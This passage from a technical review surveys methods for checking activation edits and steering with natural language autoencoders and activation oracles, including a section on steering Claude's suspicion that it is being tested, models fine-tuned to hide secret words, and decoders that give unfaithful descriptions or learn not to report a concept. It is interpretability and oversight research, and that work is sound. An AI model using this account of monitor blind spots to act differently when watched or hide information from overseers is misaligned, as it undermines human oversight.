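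A researcher can interpret an edit by having the verbalizer describe the activation before and after it and comparing the descriptions. The researcher needs several descriptions of each, because the verbalizer samples its words and would describe even the same activation differently each time. Each description is up to about 500 tokens long, so in a long conversation it's only practical to describe the activations at selected positions.

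### Adding and subtracting words

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions follow arithmetic on activations. They used word analogies, such as "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq". They gave the target model each word in a separate prompt, recorded the activations, and combined them:

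h = h(Greece) + h(Baghdad) − h(Athens)

If the descriptions reflect the arithmetic, the verbalizer should name Iraq, which appears in none of the three prompts. The test covered 30,176 combinations and the published NLAs for four models. These NLAs were trained only on single activations, never on sums or differences.

At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of descriptions named the expected word. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word (Athens in this example), even though it is closely related to Greece, one of the added words. "Greece" and its counterparts appeared in 27 to 34% of descriptions, and "Baghdad" and its counterparts in 45 to 78%.

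The verbalizer could get the right word without reading the arithmetic in two ways. First, it might write "Baghdad" and then add "Iraq" by association, the kind of error Gong and colleagues warn about. But among descriptions that mentioned neither Baghdad nor Greece, the share with the expected word was even higher, at 91 to 95%. Second, Baghdad's activation alone might lead the verbalizer to mention Iraq. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only analogies where this never happened. These rates are in brackets below. The assistant's turn begins after the word and opens with a start marker, a role name and a newline.

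| Position | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 80% (79%) | 87% (78%) | 84% (77%) | 81% (82%) |
| Start marker | 54% (46%) | 74% (40%) | 84% (70%) | 93% (89%) |
| Newline | 5% (4%) | 15% (10%) | 23% (19%) | 87% (76%) |

The results hold up well under both controls at the word itself. At the start marker, much of Gemma-3-12B's success came from analogies that didn't need the arithmetic. No model reached 2% at the role name, and only Llama did well at the newline.

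The failure at the role name probably isn't due to arithmetic, because the descriptions there hardly ever mentioned the added words either. The activation at that position may contain little information about the user's word, or may contain it in a form that the verbalizer can't express. Either way, a researcher who checked an edit only at this position could wrongly conclude that it had done nothing.

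The test is good evidence that a verbalizer can read a large linear edit whose result is known, but much weaker evidence about unintended changes. A description that names Iraq counts as a success even if it also mentions an unrelated war. The frequent mentions of Baghdad aren't necessarily mistakes, since its activation is part of the sum, but they show that an edit's inputs can remain visible alongside its result. Even at the best position, 13 to 20% of descriptions didn't include the expected word, so a change missing from one description may still be in the activation.

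Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted an original model's activation from that of a fine-tuned version and had the verbalizer describe the difference. As in the oracle experiments, the fine-tuned models were hiding secret words, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of them. Differences lack the large component that all of a model's activations share, so they are unlike the activations an NLA is trained on. Extra training on differences, with a reward for naming the word, raised the rate at which Qwen's verbalizer named new secret words from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

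In ordinary steering, the difference between the original and edited activations at the edited layer is the steering vector, so describing it could reveal an unwanted concept before anyone uses the vector. An ideal description of the toy vector (3, 0, 4) would mention nursing as well as women. But the description is the same for every prompt, so it can't show what the edit does to a particular one.

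### Concepts added to running text

Word arithmetic starts from prompts that contain little besides the word. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary steering. They built steering vectors for 58 concepts and added them to Qwen3-8B's activations while the model read 48 web documents. Another language model then judged whether each NLA description was about the concept or drifted towards it.

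They added the vectors at every position in layer 12, scaled to the median activation length there. This is a strong edit. If the vector is at right angles to an activation of that length, the edited activation has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the original.

The verbalizer was trained to describe activations from layer 24, but it named the concept more reliably when Bazzani and Mossing gave it activations from layer 12 or 18. A version that receives layers 8 to 35 together was also more sensitive, which isn't surprising because its input includes the edited layer.

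The best layer for reading an edit depends on the claim being tested. The steering vector is added at layer 12, so a description of that layer's activation that names the concept shows only that the verbalizer works. By layer 24, the model has had twelve layers to use, transform or cancel the concept, so a description from that layer is better evidence of what the edit did to the model's computation. However, a missing concept is harder to interpret there, because the model may have removed it or the verbalizer may have failed to report it.

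Bazzani and Mossing also trained the verbalizer briefly to make fewer false claims. A judge compared its descriptions with the text the target model read and with likely continuations, and rewarded accuracy. The descriptions became more accurate but named the added concepts less often. A likely reason is that an added concept is in neither the text nor its normal continuation, so the training discourages the verbalizer from mentioning it. A verbalizer that stays closer to the text may therefore be worse for checking edits.

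### Steering a model's suspicion of being tested

The most realistic of these tests concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. A model that suspects this may behave better than it would in real use. Some models write about this suspicion in their output, but others may have it without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and had the verbalizer describe the activations. A language model then graded each description, and agreed with human graders on 97% of 186 descriptions. They counted Claude as aware in a response if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Claude was aware in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where it never voiced any suspicion, and on 26% of problems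 in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was below 1% for conversations with real users.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then steered the model using the differences between its activations on a prompt that says it is being tested and on a matched control prompt. They added these vectors at every layer, at a strength of 0.1 in either direction, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measured rate of awareness and steering away lowered it. These included two question-answering tests, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, in which Claude never voiced any awareness.

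They also steered Claude away from awareness at increasing strengths on nine safety evaluations. In six of them, Claude showed almost no awareness to begin with. In the other three, awareness fell steadily as steering got stronger, both in the descriptions and in what Claude wrote.

The opposite effects of the two directions are convincing evidence that the descriptions respond to this edit, since a general disturbance would be unlikely to lower the rate in one direction and raise it in the other. They don't show how much the model's suspicion changed. Counting a response as aware after a single hit makes the measure very sensitive. If each description independently had a 0.35% chance of mentioning a test, 16% of responses would count as aware:

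1 − (1 − 0.0035)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.16

Doubling that small chance would raise the figure to about 30%. The measure is better for comparing conditions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, than for estimating how often a model thinks it is being tested.

The measure can also count a topic as a belief. The grader flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts from inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A steering vector made from a prompt about testing may likewise add the topic of testing without making the model believe it is being tested. The measure can miss awareness too. In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed this suspicion. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response with thousands, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written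 suspicion didn't mention it.

Steering changed Claude's responses as well as its activations, so some of the change in the descriptions may come from the different text. Running the steered and unsteered models over the same response and comparing the descriptions token by token would control for this. The grader also looked only for references to testing. If steering had made Claude more suspicious of users or more formal, the descriptions might well have included that, but this analysis would not have counted it. It would also be circular to validate the verbalizer with the same kind of steering that it is used to validate.

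In some models, behaviour alone reveals this edit. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Olmo3 and Qwen3 models towards awareness made them express it more often, though the effect varied between models. At some combinations of layer and steering strength, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses, so there was no text to judge. The descriptions are most useful when a model responds normally but doesn't mention that it might be under evaluation.

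### Editing the description instead

The reconstructor also allows the reverse route, in which a researcher edits the description and turns the change into a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pass both the original description z and the edited one z' through the reconstructor, then steer with the difference:

Δ = AR(z') − AR(z)

h' = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. Using the difference between the two reconstructions cancels any error e that the reconstructor makes for both texts, since (a' + e) − (a + e) = a' − a. Comparing an edited picture with the unedited reconstruction has the same advantage.

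In their first example, the couplet about the carrot, they took the description from the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then added the resulting vector at that position only. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude Opus 4.6 no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Removing the old rhyme was evidently easier than giving the model a coherent new plan. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

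Because "mouse" was in the edited text, the vector might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. The second example avoids this problem. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the system prompt and almost always gave an even one with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of one token in the system prompt, averaged the resulting differences, and steered with that average at the same token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector.

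The edited text contained nothing about which number to write, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. The random vector is an important control because small details of the prompt changed how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, and the experiment apparently doesn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The only reported check for side effects was that every answer was still a number, which is a weak test.

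Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a larger test on Qwen3-1.7B, which often interrupts its reasoning about mathematics with paragraphs that begin with "Wait" and check earlier steps. At the end of a paragraph, an NLA description usually includes a prediction of what comes next. Vitenko replaced this with a prediction of either doubt or a normal continuation, added the resulting vector once at a low strength, and counted how often the next paragraph began with doubt:

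| Added vector | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit that predicts continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit worked where it had something to change, and the random vector had little effect. The low strength matters because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

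The meaning of the edited text predicted the effect less reliably when Vitenko averaged the vectors from 35 places in one solution and added the average throughout the model's reasoning. The average of the continuation edits removed most of the doubt, and reversing it added doubt. But the average of the doubt edits didn't noticeably increase doubt, although every edited text implied that it would. Wording also affected the direction of the vectors, and five paraphrases of the continuation text produced directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.754. A vector made this way therefore contains more than the meaning a reader sees in the edited sentence. Vitenko didn't test whether the verbalizer is needed. The reconstructor might produce a similar vector from two handwritten sentences.

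The continuation vector shortened answers on a school mathematics test by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Asking the model to be concise shortened them by 34.9% with no clear loss of accuracy. On competition problems, the vector lowered accuracy by 7 points, and the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. The edited sentence didn't mention language, and the steering procedure doesn't use the verbalizer while the model is writing.

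Describing some of the steered activations might have given early warning of the switch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five cases in which an early version of Opus 4.6, without steering, answered English prompts in another language. Descriptions of its activations referred to that language well before the model wrote any of it, and hardly ever to any other foreign language.

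## Separating the edit's effect from the decoder's errors

The descriptions that hinted at Opus 4.6's language switches in advance were convincing because they hardly ever named a wrong language. But every decoder makes mistakes, so researchers who find a decoded difference must work out how often it would appear for reasons other than the edit.

### Seven controls

The cheapest controls come first.

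1. *Decode the unedited activation.* This removes mistakes that the decoder makes with or without the edit, such as a misspelt business school. A stricter version also passes the unedited activation through the code that applies the edit, in case the code does damage of its own. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes such a test. When researchers put a model's own activations back into it, its score stayed at exactly 8.84%.
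2. *Use the same random seeds for both decodings, and repeat with several seeds.* Matched seeds keep sampling noise out of the comparison, and repetition shows whether a difference depends on one lucky seed. Matching helps less with text, because one changed word can alter everything after it, so text decoders need more repeats.
3. *Add a random vector of the same length instead of the edit.* This shows how much of the difference any disturbance of that size would cause. In the Pythia experiment, random vectors of the usual length reduced the score to zero. One random vector may be unusual, so it's better to try several.
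4. *Re-encode the decoded input.* A plausible picture or text may still be a poor match for the edited activation. Re-encoding can also test a single change. If the decoder has turned a doctor into a nurse, the researcher can write "doctor" back into the text, encode both versions, and see which is closer to the edited activation.
5. *Use a second decoder trained on other data.* This helps to rule out the habits of one decoder, such as a preference for "he" when an erased embedding leaves gender open. Two decoders trained on similar web text may share a prejudice, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.
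6. *Decode pairs of real inputs that differ in a known way.* Some mistakes, such as writing "nurse" after "she", appear only after the intended change, so the unedited reconstruction can't reveal them. Biographies with only the gender words swapped can.
7. *Plant a side effect.* The researcher adds a second, known change to the edit and counts how often the decoder reveals it. The first six controls guard mainly against false alarms, while this one measures how many real changes the decoder misses. The steering vectors for 58 concepts that Bazzani and Mossing added to Qwen3-8B are a test of this kind. They also varied the strength, which shows how large a change has to be before the verbalizer mentions it.

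### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher edits the embeddings of 2,000 biographies of male doctors to change the subjects' gender to female, and wants to know whether the edit also changes their profession. The table shows how many decoded biographies name a profession other than doctor. Each count is an average over the same five seeds.

| What the decoder receives | Another profession |
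|---|---|
| Edited embedding | 620 |
| Unedited embedding | 300 |
| Unedited embedding plus a random vector of the same length | 410 |
| Embedding of the biography with only its gender words swapped | 340 |
| Edited embedding with a planted change of profession | 1,450 |

Compared with the original biographies, 620 professions have changed. The decoder gets 300 wrong without any edit. A random vector adds 110 errors to these, and a genuine change of gender, which should leave the profession alone, adds 40. If the errors simply add up, an edit that changed only gender would produce 300 + 110 + 40 = 450 wrong professions. The excess attributable to the edit is therefore

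620 − 450 = 170

The excess is 8.5% of the biographies and just over a quarter of the raw count. If the four counts are independent, the margin of error is about 70 either way, so the excess is unlikely to be chance. With only 200 biographies and the same percentages, the excess would be 17 with a margin of 22, and the researcher couldn't rule out chance.

The decoder also misses some real changes. When every embedding contained a planted change of profession, only 1,450 of the 2,000 texts showed one. Let p be the rate after the edit, f the rate expected from an edit that changes only gender, and t the rate with the planted change. The share of embeddings in which the edit really changed the profession is then

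π = (p − f) / (t − f) = (0.31 − 0.225) / (0.725 − 0.225) = 0.17

or about 340 biographies. This assumes that the side effect is as easy to decode as the planted one. If it is weaker, the decoder misses more of it, and the true number is higher.

The other two controls test this estimate. If 340 embeddings really changed, and the decoder shows 72.5% of such changes, then about 247 of the 620 texts should match the edited embedding better with the new profession than with "doctor" put back. If re-encoding gives a very different count, one of the assumptions is wrong. The second decoder may well give different raw counts, but the estimate should be similar. For example, 500 wrong professions after the edit, 330 expected and 1,330 with the planted change would also give 17%.

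This calculation requires a property to count. To find unexpected changes, a researcher can read half of the decoded texts, note anything surprising, and count it in the other half. Counting a change in the same texts where it was noticed would exaggerate how often it occurs, because people tend to notice changes that happen to be common in the sample they read.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

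Re-encoding doesn't work for descriptions. An alternative is to test whether an NLA's reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is right. Several experiments show that false descriptions can also lead to good reconstructions.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers asked Claude to write false starting descriptions for the NLA instead of its usual best guesses. For example, given an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, this NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible, meaning they weren't true of the text.

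The normal NLA was also usually wrong. Only 7.6% of its claims were judged plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, so training for better reconstruction had made its descriptions less accurate.

The false descriptions probably worked so well for two reasons. They usually still quoted the last token correctly, and reconstruction depends heavily on that part of the description. The false statements may also have varied consistently with the text, so the reconstructor could learn what each kind of falsehood stood for.

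Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "doctor" and "nurse" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If σ is the swap and z the original description, the result is

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but anyone who reads the descriptions will be wrong about every doctor and nurse.

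The proof shows only that such codes are possible. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found them in small NLAs trained on artificial stories whose true content he knew. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some of the verbalizer's false claims. When he swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's output, the share of false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

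Larger NLAs show less sign of private codes. For Qwen2.5-7B's NLA, Denamganaï found that another NLA's reconstructor recovered as much information from the descriptions as the original reconstructor did. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor had an advantage in some tests. The main problem in these models seems to be that the descriptions convey the general subject but get the details wrong.

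Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the verbalizer's claims about a text were true on Opus 4.6. Claims about the theme were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for people or other named things and 24% for details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

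They also tried to check individual claims by deleting one at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim.

Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations with false alternatives, rather than deleting them. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction clearly worse. The method misses a lot, since a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But even if the true share is several times higher, most of the details could be wrong without much effect on the reconstruction score.

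The training objective itself gives little reason to include certain details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) shows that extra information earns no reward if it leaves the average of the matching activations unchanged. Suppose a description fits these four activations equally well:

(0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.6, −0.8, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.8), (0.6, 0, −0.8)

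The reconstructor's best guess is their average, (0.6, 0, 0). A more precise description that rules out the last two leaves the same average, so it gives a reader more information without improving the reconstruction.

It is unclear whether further training makes descriptions less truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation* reports that the rate rose as reconstruction improved in three open models, which fits the fall from 21% to 7.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, descriptions became worse at revealing a text's historical period after the first 100 training steps, even though reconstruction was still improving.

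### Can a reader tell two similar accounts apart?

Many side effects change only details, so checking an edit requires knowing how well descriptions distinguish between similar possibilities. Denamganaï tested this on conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight versions of it with one or two claims changed. Another language model read the NLA's description of an activation from the end of the conversation and chose the account that best matched the description.

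The true account can stand out even without a useful description, for example because the rivals are all edits of it. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with descriptions from other conversations and used the result as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The score is the share of rivals ranked below the true account. With a score of 0.615 and a floor of 0.56, the gain is about 12%.

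That was the gain for Qwen, and Gemma's was about 25%. When the same language model read the conversation itself, the gain was 92 to 100%. Descriptions worked much better for the easier task of picking out the right conversation's account from those of other conversations, where Qwen's gains were 58 to 74%. On this evidence, a verbalizer would probably show that an edit had changed the subject from medicine to sport, but could easily fail to show a change from doctor to nurse at the same hospital.

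A researcher can also use the floor to check edits. If a judge reading descriptions of edited activations often reports signs of nursing, the researcher can shuffle the descriptions between edited and unedited inputs and see how often the judge reports nursing after the shuffle.

### When to trust a claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes rather than relying on every claim, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions. They described the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which also appeared at earlier positions were more likely to be true.

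This advice is useful for ordinary text but needs care with edits. Steering often adds the same vector at every position, so if the verbalizer decodes that vector wrongly, the mistake will recur. Adding random vectors at the same positions shows how often a disturbance alone produces repeated themes. The finding about recurrence also covers only claims about the input text, because nobody could check the claims about what the model was thinking.

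Another reply is that training removes irrelevant material. The researchers who started an NLA from false statements also tried adding a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to the end of each of Claude's normal descriptions. The sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. When Claude instead wrote a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, only 0.6% still mentioned Carthage after 200 steps.

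These experiments show that the starting descriptions don't permanently determine an NLA's opinions. But a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space and can't help the reconstructor, so training favors removing it. A false detail that varies with the text can help, and the NLA that started from false statements kept almost all of its falsehoods. An unwanted concept that appears in descriptions after an edit is more likely to vary with the text than to be the same for every activation.

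### Knowledge that comes from the verbalizer

A description can be accurate without coming from the activation. If an edit changes a man to a woman, the verbalizer might read the new gender from the activation and supply the rest from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether verbalizers reveal anything beyond the input text and their own knowledge. They tested the trained question-answering method from *LatentQA* and the untrained method Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a copy of the model while it processes a question.

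The first test used factual questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues compared the verbalizers with an ordinary copy of the model that saw the input text but no activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, this copy answered 64% correctly, the same as the trained verbalizer, while Patchscopes scored 38%. On Ministral-8B, the copy did better than both. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer has learned anything from the activations beyond the text.

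Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations, and had a language model answer questions using the recovered text. This worked about as well as the trained verbalizer on most kinds of question, so a verbalizer could also be recovering the input text internally and answering from that.

Li and colleagues taught a target model facts about fictional people, such as their country and favourite food, without teaching the verbalizer those facts. When the facts fitted common associations with the people's names, the trained verbalizer named the right country for 72% of them. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer predicted them, it got 3% right. With invented names and invented facts, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, though the target model had learned the answers.

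They also tried the reverse, with a verbalizer that knew the invented facts and a target model that didn't. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but the two methods named the right attribute 12 to 50% of the time. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even a guess from that list uses knowledge that only the verbalizer had.

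To check an edit, the researcher can also tell an ordinary language model about the intended change, for example that a doctor is now a woman, and ask it to write the new biography. If it often makes her a nurse, a verbalizer that mentions nursing may just be adding the same stereotype.

Other experiments show that verbalizers can convey more than the text. The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, which had more varied training, got some facts about fictional people right. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27% of positions. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text couldn't have produced the word reliably, because the models had learned never to say it.

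In a less artificial example, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The far more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the clues were in the text, but the descriptions made them easier for Qwen to report.

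Verbalizers can therefore pass on information from the activation, but not reliably, and they fill gaps with what they learned in training. So it's important to plant a change that the verbalizer couldn't infer from the rest of the input, such as an unusual hobby instead of a stereotypical profession.

### Blind spots for single concepts

A decoder can pass tests on many concepts and still fail on the one that matters. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained activation oracles on these models' activations. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at detecting "leaf".

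In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret word only 35%. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" but was much more likely to name "moon", and an oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

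Information about the secret word still reached the oracles. A simple classifier could identify the word from their internal activations far more often than chance. Undoing the fine-tuning in some middle layers made the oracles more likely to say the word, so they had apparently learned not to report it. This may be because the word was present throughout training but rarely helped answer the training questions, which were the same for every oracle.

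A decoder trained on edited activations to read them better may learn to ignore the steering vector if every training example contains the same one. A planted test would reveal this only if it used the same concept as that vector.

### How confident is the oracle?

An oracle's stated confidence does not help distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence on four oracles, again using secret words, with 6,000 trials for each combination of oracle and method. For three of the methods, the table shows how often a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance.

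| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number from 0 to 100 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Score every word on a list of 20 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Gemma-2-9B's oracle reported 100% confidence on nearly every trial, and Qwen3.6-27B's oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement among repeated answers was a much better indicator of whether an answer was right. In one pair of trials, the oracle reported 100% confidence both times, but its repeated answers agreed 75% of the time in the trial it got right and 10% in the one it got wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) also uses this agreement to discard unreliable answers.

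Having the oracles score a list of possible words also made them more accurate, raising the share of correct answers from 22% to 59% for Gemma-2-9B. Most wrong answers in free text were vague or generic, such as "secret" or "password", and in many of those cases the oracle still scored the right word highest on the list. A researcher who suspects a particular side effect should therefore have the oracle score it against alternatives instead of relying on it to appear in free text. A list can't include side effects that nobody has thought of, and for those agreement is the best substitute.

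Agreement between samples measures the decoder's noise but can't detect its bias. If the decoder always writes "nurse" after "she", all twenty samples will agree, and only the comparison with real pairs will reveal the mistake.

### Edits that change only the length

Some decoders can't show a change in an activation's length. Activation oracles use only the direction of each activation, NLAs scale each activation to a set length, and the image decoder of Allakhverdov and colleagues rescales every patch. Rescaling helps in training because it keeps inputs within the decoder's expected range. But if an edit changes only the length, any difference between the original and edited decodings is noise.

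Such an edit can still change what the model does. In most transformers, each layer rescales the running total before processing it, then adds its update to the original, unscaled total. Suppose the total is (3, 4) and the next layer adds (4, −3). The result is (7, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original. If an edit first doubles the total to (6, 8), the layer adds the same update and the result is (10, 5), with a similarity of 0.89. The update now changes the total's direction less, but a decoder that rescales its input would give the same output for (6, 8) as for (3, 4).

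Rescaling can also suggest a side effect that didn't happen. The steering vector at the beginning changed (1, 2, 3) to (4, 2, 7) and left the second number, the count of other women in the text, at 2. Scaled to length 1, the two activations are about (0.27, 0.53, 0.80) and (0.48, 0.24, 0.84). The second number seems to have fallen by more than half, so a decoder might leave the other women out of the biography.

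Cosine similarity also ignores length, so re-encoding doesn't solve the problem if cosine similarity is the only measure. The simplest remedy is to report each activation's length before and after the edit, which rises from 3.7 to 8.3 in this example. A researcher can also decode activations from a later layer, where a change in length may have become a change in direction, as it did when (3, 4) was doubled.

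## Edits that no real input would produce

A decoder that rescales activations to a fixed length can't show that an edit changed the length. Other parts of an edit can be lost even when the decoder receives the full activation, because decoders usually train only on natural activations, the ones that the target model produces for real inputs without an edit. An off-distribution edit moves the activation away from these, so the decoder may return an ordinary-looking image or text that reflects only part of the edit.

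### What the decoder leaves out

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and all natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1. The angle encodes the colour of a car, with red at (1, 0), yellow near (0.6, 0.8) and cyan at (−1, 0). The decoder returns a picture for the natural activation closest to the one it receives.

An edit adds (0.2, 1.6) to the activation for a red car, which gives (1.2, 1.6). The closest point on the circle is (0.6, 0.8), so the decoder returns a yellow car. The edit splits into a decoded part and a lost part:

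(0.2, 1.6) = (−0.4, 0.8) + (0.6, 0.8)

The lost part has length 1 and the decoded part only 0.89, so the picture leaves out more than it shows, and cosine similarity would not detect the loss. The picture is also misleading about the first number. The edit raised it from 1 to 1.2, while a real yellow car would have lowered it to 0.6.

To turn the car cyan, someone might steer in a straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). At 45% of the way, the activation is (0.1, 0). The closest natural activation is still (1, 0), so the decoder returns the original red car. At 55%, the activation is (−0.1, 0), and the decoded car is suddenly cyan. At the midpoint, the activations for all colours are equally close, and a decoder trained to minimize squared error might return their average, a grey car.

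Real decoders don't follow the nearest-point rule exactly, because their training doesn't determine what they return for unnatural activations. They can also produce blur or noise, which is less misleading than a sharp picture of a red car because the researcher can see that something is wrong.

### Why no prompt matches a steered activation exactly

Ordinary steering of language models has been proved to lead to activations that no prompt produces. The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, in which Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different unedited activations at their last token. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random weights from which training starts, and "injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs.

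The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights θ:

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here r(s; θ) is the activation for prompt s. If every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, then so is g. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two activations differ. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore have probability zero of falling in that set, and they show that this probability is still zero after a finite number of gradient descent steps.

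The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite prompt length and starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution. It doesn't cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to a limited set of values, or functions with a kink. Nikolaou and colleagues compared billions of pairs of prompts on six language models and found no pair whose activations were within 10⁻⁶ of each other.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) extends this argument to a steering vector added at every token position. If the vector is random, the steered activation almost surely differs from the natural activation of every prompt at every position. The same holds for a mean-difference vector if the example prompts used to compute it vary in length and in their tokens. Someone could design a vector that produces an exact match at one position, but the match would almost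 surely fail at the next. These theorems don't cover every edit. For example, replacing all of one prompt's activations with those of another produces activations that match a prompt.

The result is weaker than it sounds because it rules out only exact matches with the activations that prompts produce, not close ones. Prompts form a countable set, meaning they can be numbered one by one. Fractions do too, and a random point on the number line almost surely misses every fraction, yet some fractions are arbitrarily close to it. The theorem about random vectors also holds for vectors a billionth of a unit long, which would make no difference to a decoder.

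The number of possible prompts also doesn't determine how close any of their activations comes to a steered one. An activation in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model has 2,048 numbers. If each could take only two values, there would be about 10⁶¹⁶ combinations, fewer than the 10⁶²⁰ possible prompts of 124 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000. Whether any of those prompts produces an activation close to the steered one depends on how the model arranges its activations, which only experiments can show. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work, but some of their experiments are relevant.

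### How close prompts come

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one gives a matching activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It needs the activations at every position.

Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three chat models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They used one steering vector that stops the model from refusing harmful requests and another that gives it an evil persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from the unsteered activations, where the distance for the right token was close to zero. After steering, even the closest token was far away, and the search failed at the first position for every model and prompt.

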